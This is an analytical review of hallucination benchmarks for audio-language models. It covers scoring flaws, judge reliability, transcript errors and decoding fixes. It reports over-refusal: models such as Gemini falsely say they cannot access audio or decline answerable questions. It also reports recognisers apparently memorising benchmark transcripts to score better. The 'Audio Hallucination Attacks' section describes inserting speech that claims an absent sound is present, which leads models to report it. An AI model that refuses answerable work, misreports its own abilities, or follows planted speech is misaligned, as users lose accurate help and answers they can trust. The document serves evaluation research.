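$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{all questions in the domain}}$$

Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio answered "yes" too often, especially on questions about order and counting. A high proportion of "yes" answers indicates bias only if it exceeds the proportion of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

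Refusals probably explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's low scores. On the loudness questions, which asked it to choose between two instances of a word, it scored 0.00%, while guessing would have given about 50%. To get every question wrong by choosing an instance, a model would have to identify the louder one and name the other. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini refused often on most speech tasks. Asked whether two voices overlapped, it replied, "As an AI, I don't have access to external audio files". The scoring software labels this a refusal, which counts as wrong because it does not match the answer key.

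A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answered one question in five and guessed between two options would score 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. That is close to Gemini's 9.84% on overlapping voices, although Gemini's actual mix of refusals and wrong answers may be different.

Kuan and Lee also seem to have counted unusable replies as errors in 2024, although they say that they excluded replies without a clear "yes" or "no". They mention that Gemini sometimes replied that it was a text-based model and could not listen to sounds. On questions about the order of sounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a usable answer 67.9% of the time and had an accuracy of 35.7%. This fits the other published figures only if the unusable replies counted as errors. The accuracy among usable answers would then be 35.7 / 67.9, or about 53%, which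 is slightly above chance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash can process sound, since it identified 83.6% of the animals in AQUA-Bench, but in another HalluAudio example it wrote, "Please provide the audio." Some recordings may never have reached the model because of a technical fault, in which case its replies were accurate and the benchmark recorded them as failures. Either way, an average of 16.60% is not evidence that it hallucinated on 83.40% of the questions.

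### Whether a refusal is a hallucination

Zhao and colleagues call false refusals "a distinct hallucination mode". This fits badly with their definition of a hallucination as a claim that the sound does not support, because a model that answers "I cannot determine" makes no claim about the sound.

Some refusals do contain a false statement. Phi-4-Multimodal replied that a clip did not provide enough information to determine whether the voices in it overlapped. They did overlap, so if the overlap was audible, the reply was false and a user might have believed it. A model's claim that it has no access to a recording it has received is also false, but it is a claim about the model itself. GPT-4o-Audio declined to report what a woman said, replying that it could not help with "identifying specific speakers". That reply reflects a policy, and it would be odd to call it a hallucination.

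The last example is also awkward because no woman was speaking. HalluAudio's appendix describes questions like this as unanswerable by design, but it counts refusals to answer them as false refusals, since the expected answer is that no woman speaks in the recording. That answer is better than a refusal because it corrects the user's mistake, though a refusal is still much better than inventing a woman's words.

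Soi and colleagues object more generally to treating correctness as a measure of hallucination, and they count an admission of uncertainty as grounded. Nesterenko and colleagues score hallucinations and over-refusals separately. If the recording does not settle a question, they count any substantive answer as a hallucination.

One of their experiments shows how much this choice affects the results. They asked Qwen2-Audio 100 questions about synthesised speech, 40 of which had no answer in the recording. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 37 of those 40 and refused 4 of the other 60. When told to say so if the recording lacked the information, it answered only 7 of the 40 but refused 37 of the 60. By their scoring, hallucinations fell from 92.5% to 17.5%, and over-refusals rose from 6.7% to 61.7%. If both kinds of failure counted as hallucinations, the instruction would seem to have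 increased them slightly, from 41 to 44.

It is better to score the two failures separately. An invented answer can mislead a user who has no reason to doubt it, while a refusal at least prompts the user to look elsewhere.

### Comparing a recording with a written text

More than half of HalluAudio's speech questions depend on recognising particular words. The most direct are the 613 that give the model a written text and ask whether the recording matches it. Of these, 303 test whether the model can detect a deletion and 310 whether it can detect a swap. To answer properly, a model has to hear the words and compare them with the text, so the benchmark does not simply assume that the model hears correctly.

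Step-Audio-2 scored 14.15% on the swapped words and 2.53% on the deleted ones. Whether these low scores show poor hearing depends on how often the right answer is "no", which Zhao and colleagues do not state. They balanced the benchmark across domains, tasks and types of hallucination, but do not mention balancing the "yes" and "no" answers.

The scores suggest how the right answers are split between "yes" and "no". Suppose a model answers every question and accepts matching texts at least as often as altered ones, which is a very low standard. Its accuracy then cannot fall below the share of questions with the less common right answer. If half the texts matched their recordings, for example, a model that always said "yes" would score 50%. A score of 2.53% therefore implies that at least 97% of the deletion questions have the same right answer. For the swapped words, the corresponding figure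 is about 86%.

That answer is most likely "no", since the tasks are about altered texts. Step-Audio-2 rarely refused speech questions, so refusals don't explain its scores well. Most likely, nearly all the texts were altered and the model answered "yes" to nearly all of them. If the set was instead balanced, the model must have answered almost every question wrongly, which would require it to process the audio very accurately and the scoring to be faulty.

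If nearly every right answer is "no", the scores are weak evidence of how well a model hears. Step-Audio-2 may have missed the alterations, or noticed them but judged the text close enough, or it may say "yes" to any question of this form. High scores are no easier to interpret. MiMo-Audio got 91.22% on swapped words and 72.73% on deleted ones, but a model that always said "no" would do even better on such a set. MiMo-Audio's 79.59% on word order is some independent evidence that it can pick out individual words.

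Models may also be able to reject some of the swapped texts without listening, because a sentence often reads like a mistake after software exchanges two of its words. A sentence that has lost an adjective usually still reads well, which may be why nine of the eleven models did worse on deleted words than on swapped ones. A run without the recordings, like those of Foo and colleagues on MMAU, would test this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

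The remedy is the method Kuan and Lee used for sounds in 2024. Each recording would appear once with its exact transcript and once with an altered one, and a model would get credit only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. A model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" would get no credit.

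## Hallucination tests with free answers

Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests miss anything a model invents alongside a correct answer, such as the parade in the mountie example. To catch such details, researchers let models answer in their own words and have a judge model grade the whole answer. The simplest task is to describe a recording. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 OpenAI and Google models describe recordings from their 1,000-recording benchmark, AudioCapBench, and a judge model scored the descriptions for accuracy, completeness and fabricated content. Other researchers ask questions that contain a false assumption, such as how often a cat meows in a recording without a cat, and check whether the model corrects it.

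### How MISHAP-Bench works

MISHAP-Bench, which Soi and colleagues released in September 2026, has 12,000 open questions about 3,000 recordings, 1,000 each of music, speech and other sounds. Each recording has a written description from its source dataset, which is a transcript for speech and a caption for most other recordings.

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an Nvidia model that accepts audio, wrote four questions for each recording, using the audio and its description. Two are context questions about what the recording contains, and two are knowledge questions about related facts in the outside world. The questions use seven strategies to prompt false statements.

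| Strategy | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted premise | Context | Asks how many drum-kit hits are audible, when a guitarist is making the percussive sounds |
| Absent premise | Context | Asks how many times a cat meows, when only a doorbell rings |
| False negation | Context | Claims that the speaker never names William, when the speaker does |
| Niche specifics | Knowledge | Asks for the exact date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima |
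| Unknowable provenance | Knowledge | Asks who recorded a shattering glass, and with which microphone |
| False authority | Knowledge | Cites the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", a book that does not exist |
| False premise | Knowledge | Describes Alberta as a US state |

A model can answer all of these questions without hallucinating. It can say that there is no cat, or that nobody could identify the microphone from the sound. Some of the questions have a straightforward answer. For example, the second atomic strike was on 9 August 1945.

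Another language model, MiniMax M3, wrote a rubric for each question with criteria for hallucinated and grounded answers. Soi and colleagues give the example of a question about violin technique in a piano recording. A rubric that accepted only an explicit correction would wrongly fail the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", so they would broaden it to accept an admission of uncertainty.

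The judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, then reads the question, the answer, the description and the rubric. For knowledge questions it can also run up to three web searches. An unsupported detail can make an answer hallucinated even if the main point is right. The final score is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{answers judged hallucinated}}{\text{all answers}} \times 100\%$$

The formula counts answers rather than claims, so an answer with six invented claims counts the same as an answer with one. It also favours models that give short answers, because a longer answer is more likely to contain an invented claim.

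### Results for ten models

| Model | Context questions | Knowledge questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 73.1% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 65.2% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
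| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers. Qwen2.5-Omni, a much older model with seven billion parameters, did about as well, and it did far better than its successor, Qwen3-Omni.

Part of the reason is that Qwen2.5-Omni often declines to answer, as it did on roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions about speech and other sounds. When a question asked for unknowable details such as the microphone, it hallucinated only 1.4% of the time, compared with 34.2% for Gemini. But when a question stated a falsehood as fact, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated 54.6% of the time and Gemini 25.8%. MISHAP-Bench has no score for over-refusal, so it does not penalize models for declining.

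All ten models hallucinated most on music and least on speech. The table shows the split for the two best models and the worst.

| Recording and question type | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, context | 73.6% | 56.8% | 87.2% |
| Music, knowledge | 35.2% | 38.5% | 84.9% |
| Other sounds, context | 62.6% | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| Other sounds, knowledge | 18.3% | 15.2% | 60.2% |
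| Speech, context | 9.5% | 37.2% | 63.9% |
| Speech, knowledge | 19.9% | 18.1% | 68.3% |

Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence against a false assumption, while music and other sounds need more interpretation. The descriptions the judge relies on may also contribute to the difference, because a transcript contains nearly everything a speaker says, but a caption rarely lists every instrument in a song. If a model correctly mentions a tambourine that the caption leaves out, the judge has no evidence for it.

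Soi and colleagues designed every question to provoke a hallucination, so the hallucination rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting errors in ordinary use.

Soi and colleagues also had people grade 1,000 answers from each of two closed tests, AHa-Bench and HalluAudio, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. The graders found far fewer hallucinations than the original scoring implied, because that scoring counted admissions of uncertainty and incomplete answers as errors.

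### Asking about a sound as if it were there

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than the audio does. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (March 2026), researchers at the University of Maryland and Adobe asked Gemini 3 Pro about a recording of ocean waves. The model correctly said no when asked whether seagulls were audible, but when asked how far away the seagulls seemed to be, it described seagulls that weren't in the recording.

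AHA-Eval, a benchmark of about 6,500 questions, systematically tested whether models accept sounds that are absent from a recording. For each recording, Gemini 3 Pro read the captions and proposed four sounds that they did not mention. Two were plausible in the setting, such as a dog in an outdoor scene, and two were unrelated to it. One question asked whether the sound was present, and another presupposed it by asking how, when, where or why it occurred. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the answer accepted the absent sound.

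| Model | Unrelated sound, asked | Unrelated sound, presupposed | Plausible sound, asked | Plausible sound, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.88% | 59.67% | 22.02% | 71.07% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.90% | 87.05% | 15.63% | 89.03% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.63% | 76.25% | 21.35% | 85.99% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.58% | 68.74% | 28.32% | 79.19% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.35% | 84.37% | 64.34% | 90.67% |
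| R1-AQA | 71.68% | 79.97% | 80.14% | 77.63% |

Audio Flamingo 3 almost never reported an unrelated sound when asked directly, but it accepted 87% of them when the question presupposed they were there. So a model can pass a yes-or-no test and still readily report sounds that aren't there in conversation, where users often presuppose things. R1-AQA was the exception, doing badly on both kinds of question.

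In a second attack, the researchers added synthesised speech to the start of the recording, with a voice claiming to hear the absent sound. They then asked the model either to describe everything it heard or to answer a question that presupposed the sound. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 79.65% for Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from this attack when the absent sound was plausible and the question presupposed it. This is the highest of Gemini's eight results, and the lowest is 10.88%. The abstract's figure for Audio Flamingo 3, 95.35%, matches none of that model's eight detailed results, which range from 1.90% to 99.19%.

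The added speech seems to have a large effect. Audio Flamingo 3's rate for unrelated sounds rose from 1.90% with the direct question to 58.50% with the request for a description. However, the question changed along with the recording, so the speech may not explain the whole increase. Presupposing questions allow a fairer comparison. For plausible sounds, adding the speech raised the success rate for all six models, by between 5 and 18 points. For unrelated sounds, it raised the rate for four models but lowered it for Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4 Audio.

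In one published example, a woman says, "So, I can hear a piano playing", over a recording of bells, a train whistle and a crowd. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed her sentence almost perfectly and then reported two short piano phrases. It may have mistaken the bells for a piano because of what she said. In another example, Audio Flamingo 3 placed a non-existent police siren between 1.2 and 2.2 seconds, possibly when the voice says "police siren".

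The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input influences the next word. Qwen2.5-Omni gave the audio less weight when a question presupposed a sound than when it asked about the sound directly. This suggests that the model relied on the question and neglected the recording.

Low attention to the audio cannot fully explain hallucinations, though. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 recordings without asking it any misleading questions. On average, the model gave the audio about as much weight when it named an invented sound as when it named a real one. For one recording, it correctly reported flowing water but also reported a bleating goat that wasn't there. The two reports drew mainly on different moments in the recording, but silencing the moments used for the goat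 removed both the goat and the water from the description.

Readers should check which AHA-Eval a paper means. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, had already given that name to a different benchmark in December 2025. It concerns the order, number and duration of sounds, and it sorts errors into four types:

- **Event omission:** the answer leaves out an audible sound.
- **False event identity:** the answer invents a sound or gives a real one the wrong label.
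- **Temporal relation error:** the answer puts sounds in the wrong order or confuses cause and effect.
- **Quantitative temporal error:** the answer gives a wrong count or compares durations wrongly.

Gemini 2.5 had error rates of 74.7%, 80.8%, 34.8% and 58.3% on the four types. The first rate measures omissions, such as leaving out a faint hiss, which are not hallucinations in the usual sense because the model has not claimed anything false.

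### Subtracting the answer a model would give without the audio

If a model relies too much on the question, one remedy is to work out what it would say without the recording and steer it away from that. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, run the model twice for every token, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Audio-aware decoding combines the two:

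$$\text{new score} = (1 + \alpha) \times \text{score with audio} - \alpha \times \text{score with silence}$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model is asked about a dog that isn't in the recording and gives "yes" a score of 3.0 with the recording and 3.0 with silence, while "no" gets 2.5 and 1.0. Without the correction, the model answers "yes". With α = 1, the new score is 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 for "yes" and 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 for "no". The answer changes to "no" because the recording made "no" more likely and the correction amplifies that effect.

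On yes-or-no questions about randomly chosen sounds, combining the method with an instruction to focus on the audio raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.8% to 76.2%. This helped less with sounds that often accompany those in the recording. For these, the F1 score, which in this test rewards correct "no" answers, rose from 0.247 to 0.435, but accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.0%, which is below chance. Apparently the model said "no" more often without getting better at telling which sounds were absent.

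Soi and colleagues tested audio-aware decoding on eight open models in MISHAP-Bench, along with three similar methods from research on text and images. Only audio-aware decoding lowered the overall hallucination rate of every model, by 11 points on average. The reductions ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to 18.8 for MiMo-Audio, which still hallucinated in 56.0% of its answers. The other three methods each changed the average rate by less than two points.

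These results seem at odds with those in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nearly the same methods on multiple-choice benchmarks. There, audio-aware decoding helped Qwen2.5-Omni most, raising its accuracy on MMAR from 45.1% to 54.3%, while Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on MMAU fell from 75.0% to 73.9%. On MISHAP-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 improved by 15.3 points and Qwen2.5-Omni hardly at all.

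The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Lin and colleagues found that the two best methods corrected 41% of the errors in which Qwen2.5-Omni claimed to have received no audio and 34% of its guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of its confident wrong answers. Turning a refusal into a correct choice raises accuracy, but it cannot lower a hallucination rate that already counts the refusal as grounded.

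### Grading an answer without hearing the recording

Every hallucination rate in MISHAP-Bench depends on a judge model that is not given the audio. To test the judge, Soi and colleagues had seven graduate researchers grade 1,000 answers. The judge agreed with them on 90.1%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.797. Agreement between the human graders was 4.2 points higher. The hallucination rates of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni differ by only 0.4 points, so a judge that disagrees with people on one answer in ten cannot be used to determine which model hallucinates less.

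The 90.1% may be somewhat too high, because Soi and colleagues used disagreements on the human-graded answers to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, and they describe no separate set for the final measurement. However, the judge's overall rates were also close to the human ones on answers from AHa-Bench and HalluAudio. The rubrics increased agreement the most, and web search made little difference.

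The human graders could listen to the recordings, but they also saw the description and the rubric. If a description left something out, they might have noticed the omission or trusted the text. Soi and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can miss audible details and suggest using judges that can process audio.

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* shows how an incomplete caption can lead to a correct answer being counted as a hallucination. In one of its examples, Qwen3-Omni describes the hi-hat in a hip-hop track. The answer key marks the hi-hat as absent, although it lists a snare, a kick drum and a crash cymbal. The key seems to be based on captions that did not mention a hi-hat. The researchers had removed recordings whose captions contradicted each other, but captions can agree and still be incomplete. A hip-hop track without a hi-hat is possible but unusual, so Qwen3-Omni may well have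 been right. Captions are much more likely to omit a plausible sound that is present than an implausible one, such as a police siren in a ballad, because implausible sounds are rarely there at all. This could explain part of the higher success rates for plausible sounds.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because its wording differs from the reference. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against captions. In one case they describe, a model correctly reported "people laughing", but the caption read "chuckle or chortle", so GPT-4o recorded both an omitted event and a false one. They conclude that published hallucination rates may be too high.

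With speech, the judge compares the answer with a transcript, so it can't tell a misheard word from an invented one. For example, the transcript of the recording in which a speaker names William might read "William left before dawn". A false-negation question might be, "The speaker never mentions William, so who left before dawn?" A model that mishears the name answers, "Gillian left before dawn." The transcript contains William but not Gillian, so the judge would presumably grade the answer as hallucinated.

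That verdict fits the definition Soi and colleagues use, but the model reported a similar-sounding name rather than making one up. Because it didn't recognize the name William in the audio, it had no basis for rejecting the false claim about him. A second model might recognize "William" correctly, but still accept the false claim and invent a Gillian to fit it. The test would count both answers as hallucinations.

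Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated on only 9.5% of the context questions about speech, so hallucinations caused by mishearing can make up at most that share of its answers to those questions. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the limit is 37.2%.

The judge's instructions for knowledge questions exempt mishearing as "a perception error, not invention". If the model had said "Gillian" in passing while answering a question about the history of Alberta, for example, the judge should not have counted it as a hallucination. The same mistake can therefore count as a hallucination in one type of question but not in another. The judge also can't apply the exemption reliably, because it has only the transcript and the answer.

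## Where benchmarks take a correct transcript for granted

In March 2026, Tay and colleagues complained that benchmarks for audio-language models "often evaluate task success, implicitly assuming that upstream ASR outputs are sufficiently reliable". They make this complaint in one sentence of their review of earlier work and do not examine any benchmark to support it. Their own results show that recognisers often fail on realistic speech, which makes the assumption unsafe but does not show that benchmark developers make it.

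Of the nine works the passage cites, AudioBench, VoiceBench and MMAU test general audio understanding. Tay and colleagues describe the other six as attempts to highlight hallucination and instability: AHa-Bench, VocalBench, VocalBench-DF, WildSpeech-Bench, a test of multimodal models on corrupted inputs, and a hallucination benchmark for speech models by Koudounas and colleagues. The complaint about "these benchmarks" could refer to all nine or only to the last six. The same complaint could also apply to HalluAudio and MISHAP-Bench, which came out later, and to AHELM, which Tay and colleagues do not cite.

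Read literally, the complaint is that developers treat the transcript a model works from as correct. A weaker reading is that they do not check whether a wrong answer came from a misheard word. If a teacher reads out an arithmetic test, a pupil who hears "nineteen" as "ninety" loses the same mark as a pupil who cannot add. Even if the teacher does not assume that everyone heard the numbers correctly, the marks do not show who misheard.

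Developers can rely on a correct transcript when they choose recordings, write questions, compare models with cascades, judge written replies or grade spoken ones.

### Recordings that are easy to transcribe

The simplest way to keep mishearing out of a test is to use speech that machines transcribe easily. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, a benchmark for voice assistants with 10,497 questions. They rewrote any text that a speech synthesis program might misread, so that "$31,000" became "thirty-one thousand dollars", then converted the questions to speech with three such programs. They regenerated each clip until it scored above 3.8 out of 5 on UTMOS, software that predicts how natural a voice sounds to listeners. They then transcribed the clips with Whisper-large-v3 and kept the version of each question with the lowest word error rate.

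This filter is reasonable because synthesis programs sometimes garble words, and it would be unfair to blame a model for misunderstanding a question that nobody could follow. But the filter also removes most of the difficulty of listening, so the scores are weak evidence of how an assistant would handle a mumbled question. Real speech can be much harder to transcribe than synthetic speech. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children's speech.

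The filter applies only to the spoken questions. Many of the recordings used with these questions come from existing collections and include real conversations and background noise. A question that Whisper transcribes well can still be hard for another model. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B correctly answered 59.2% of one set of questions about images when they were written, but only 42.9% when they were spoken. Wang and colleagues' two scores do not show how much of this 16.3-point drop came from misheard words and how much from weaker reasoning about spoken questions.

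Human recordings can also be easy to transcribe. MISHAP-Bench takes its speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and from Common Voice, which also supplies all the speech in HalluAudio. Tay and colleagues cite both collections when they write that recognisers now routinely get fewer than 5% of words wrong on curated benchmarks. Common Voice is the harder of the two because it includes recordings with background noise. Still, Gemini 3.7 Flash's hallucination rate of 9.5% on MISHAP-Bench's context questions about speech may well understate its rate on phone calls or in crowded rooms.

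### Questions written from transcripts

In HalluAudio, software put words from the transcripts into question templates, such as "How many times does the word '[AAA]' appear in the recording?" If a speaker says "never" three times but the transcript has it only twice, the answer key will be wrong, and a model that correctly answers three will be marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues had people check the questions against the recordings, which should have caught many such errors.

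MISHAP-Bench relies on the transcript at more stages. The model that wrote the questions had both the recording and the transcript. Three text-only steps then checked that each question used its intended strategy, produced the rubric, and judged the replies. If a transcript had "Gillian" where the speaker said "William", a question meant to contain a falsehood might state that the speaker never mentions Gillian. That statement would be true, so a model would be right to accept it, but the judge would probably record a hallucination.

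Developers can avoid this problem by writing the transcript first. For CoRe-Bench, one of the new datasets in *AHELM*, a language model wrote conversations and a speech synthesis program read them out. An answer key based on such a transcript is reliable unless the program misreads it. However, synthetic speech is a less realistic test of listening than human speech, which somebody has to transcribe correctly.

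### Cascades as a yardstick

*AHELM* uses its cascades to work out what information a task requires. If a cascade identifies a speaker's emotion poorly, *AHELM* infers that the cues are in the tone of voice. This inference is valid only if the recogniser transcribed the words correctly.

*AHELM* attributes the low ranking of cascades on MUStARD, the sarcasm test, to tone and the interaction between characters, and its developers inspected the sitcom clips by hand to confirm this explanation. It is probably right, but they score MUStARD only by whether the final answer is correct, so a recogniser that missed words under the studio laughter would have produced the same ranking.

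MuTox, which tests whether models can detect toxic speech in many languages, has a similar problem. The models' average accuracy was 95.6% in French, 59.2% in Vietnamese and 57.9% in English. Because the cascades showed a similar pattern, *AHELM* suggests that the English part is harder or better curated. That is plausible for English, which recognisers usually transcribe well. In Vietnamese, both the cascades and the end-to-end models may have scored low because they misrecognised more words.

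*AHELM* comes close to stating the assumption when it describes recognisers as "strong at reliably transcribing human speech". It has some evidence for this, since the cascades came second, third and fifth of 17 systems at transcribing noisy speech. However, that test added noise to audiobook readings, in which one person speaks clearly.

### Judges that read text

Judge models usually compare a reply with a written reference. In MISHAP-Bench, the judge's instructions for knowledge questions describe this reference, which for speech is the transcript, as "a trusted account of what is in the clip".

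*AHELM* uses GPT-4o in the same way to grade free answers. Its developers preferred a text-only judge because it was cheaper and because an audio-language model might be biased when grading its own replies. They graded 197 replies themselves, and the judge's score matched theirs exactly on 50.8% and was within one point on 83.8%.

A judge that reads only text cannot tell whether a model misheard a word or invented it, even if the judge's ratings closely match people's. When the model answered "Gillian" instead of "William", for example, such a judge could not tell which had happened. A judge that could listen to the recording might notice that the two names sound alike, but it could also mishear them.

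### Spoken answers

Grading is harder when a model answers aloud. Wang and colleagues divide the work among several programs. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, grades the text that the assistant produces along with its speech, and UTMOS rates the voice. Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the spoken answer, and software checks whether this transcript matches the assistant's text. The score for most tasks is the product of the three results:

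$$\text{score} = \text{content} \times \text{speech quality} \times \text{consistency}$$

To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divide by the length of the longer text, ignoring spaces. Consistency is presumably one minus this error rate.

A mistake by Whisper therefore lowers the assistant's score. Suppose an assistant earns 80% for content and 80% for its voice, and says exactly what it wrote. It should score 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or 64%. If Whisper gets a tenth of the characters wrong, the last factor falls to 0.9 and the score to 57.6%, even though the assistant's speech matched its text.

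An assistant can also say something different from what it wrote. The judge grades only the written answer, so a false statement in the speech affects only the consistency score. The table applies the published formula to three hypothetical answers, assuming Whisper transcribes them perfectly.

| Written answer | Spoken answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| You can take the tablets together | You can't take the tablets together | 93% |
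| Yes | No | 100% |
| B | The answer is B | 0% |

In the first row, the spoken answer reverses the advice, but only two characters out of 30 differ, so the assistant loses 7% of its score. The other two results come from a special rule for answers shorter than ten characters, which Wang and colleagues added because some models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Under this rule, two short answers count as identical, and a short answer and a longer one count as completely different. An assistant that writes the correct answer, "Yes", but says "No" can therefore get full marks.

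### Errors in the reference transcripts

Answer keys and text-only judges are only as accurate as the reference transcripts they rely on, which contain mistakes. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI (2026) examined the English test set of VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of European Parliament speeches. They ran four recognisers on every clip and flagged an error in the reference when all four made the same correction.

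Lebryk and colleagues flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of the test set, but the errors affect only about 3% of its words. Because four recognisers could all make the same mistake, the researchers compared the flagged errors with human corrections published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In the part of the data that people had checked, 93% of the flagged errors also appeared in those corrections. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) also reports that people confirmed errors in VoxPopuli, but it shares several authors with the Hume AI study and so is not independent evidence.

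Many of the errors are minor. In one example, the reference has "in a position" where the speaker said "in a role". The references also regularly leave out an audible "thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech.

How much these errors matter depends on the question. If a question depended on one randomly chosen word, the answer key would be wrong about 3% of the time. If it asked whether a whole clip matched its reference transcript, as in some of HalluAudio's questions, the key would be wrong about 40% of the time. These figures apply only to VoxPopuli, which Lebryk and colleagues chose partly because it was known to have many errors. HalluAudio, MISHAP-Bench and AHELM do not use speech from it.

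Some disagreements have no right answer. Tay and colleagues point out that transcribers have to decide whether to keep filler words and unfinished phrases, and that the conventions differ between languages.

### Recognisers that repeat the errors

Lebryk and colleagues also tested 11 open recognisers to see how often they reproduced the mistakes in the references. They calculated

$$\text{share repeated} = \frac{\text{reference errors that the recogniser reproduces}}{\text{all flagged reference errors}}$$

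For a recogniser that had itself helped to flag the errors, they used the errors on which the other three agreed.

| Recognisers | Word error rate on VoxPopuli | Reference errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The six with the lowest error rates | 5.4–5.8% | 18–30% |
| The other five | 6.5% or more | 10% or less |

The six models are Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Granite Speech, Parakeet, Phi-4-Multimodal and Higgs Audio v3. Higgs comes from Boson AI, where Tay and colleagues work.

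Repeating a mistake in the reference improves a recogniser's score, because the scoring software counts the wrong word as correct. This could explain much of the gap between the two groups. As a rough calculation, if 3% of the reference words are wrong, a recogniser that repeats 30% of the errors lowers its word error rate by 0.9 percentage points, while one that repeats 10% lowers it by 0.3. The 0.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 0.7-point gap between 5.8% and 6.5%.

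The recognisers often seem to have recognised the right words. When Lebryk and colleagues played only a short stretch of sound around an error, several recognisers wrote what the speaker had said. Many also repeated fewer errors when a generic synthetic voice read the speech. For five of the six, adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a clip removed most of the copied errors. On synthetic speech, the same five repeated 4 to 10 percentage points more errors when a VoxPopuli clip was added than when the unrelated conversation was added.

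Apparently, these recognisers can identify VoxPopuli clips by their sound, and they then imitate the dataset's transcripts. It is unclear how they learned this. In the published version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the six recognisers repeated slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

In another experiment, the researchers silenced a spoken number and checked whether the recogniser still wrote it. On LibriSpeech, the highest rates were around 40%. The recognisers could have guessed some numbers from the rest of the sentence, and the rates were only slightly lower on new audiobook recordings, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of these cases. But a recogniser that writes a number it cannot have heard is hallucinating, and if the guess is right, it counts as correct in the word error rate.

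These findings also make it harder to determine from a transcript what a model detected in the audio. In some cases, a model left a phrase such as "thank you, Mr President" out of its transcript but included it when Lebryk and colleagues had it translate the same speech into Spanish, so it had evidently detected the words.

### How much of the complaint survives

In most of these benchmarks, the model receives a recording, and an end-to-end model has no transcript to work from. Each HalluAudio question, for instance, comes with the raw audio. A model that mishears an important word will usually answer wrongly and lose marks, so the score partly measures mishearing. The strong claim that developers treat the model's transcript as correct is therefore wrong about most of these benchmarks.

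Tay and colleagues themselves say that modern voice agents can often sustain a fluent conversation even when a transcript made afterwards contains errors. So if a speech recogniser fails on a recording, that is weak evidence that an end-to-end model failed on it too.

Some benchmarks also test transcription directly. AHELM reports word error rates for audiobooks in eight languages, for noisy English speech, and for read sentences in languages as different as Finnish and Zulu. HalluAudio has 613 questions about whether a recording matches a written text, although nearly all of them seem to have the same correct answer. Tay and colleagues say only that benchmarks "often" assume reliable transcription, and they do not name any that avoid the assumption. However, the works they cite include exceptions. For example, SHALLOW, by Koudounas and colleagues, measures hallucinations in the transcripts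 themselves.

A version of the strong claim holds for scoring. The MISHAP-Bench judge has to rely on the reference transcript, and Wang and colleagues use Whisper to transcribe what an assistant said. Some of *AHELM*'s conclusions about cascades depend on accurate recognisers. In each case, the developers need an accurate text that the tested model never sees.

The weaker claim, that developers do not trace wrong answers to misheard words, is mostly right. A separate transcription test cannot show whether mishearing caused a particular wrong answer, because it uses different recordings. *AHELM* can show that a model transcribes audiobooks well, but when the model answers a question about a sitcom line incorrectly, it may still have misheard that line.

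Transcription scores themselves can also be misleading. When *AHELM* asked Qwen2-Audio for only a transcript, the model began with "The speech is in English, saying" and then gave the correct words. Unless the scoring software removes those six words, an otherwise perfect transcript of a 12-word sentence has an error rate of 50%.

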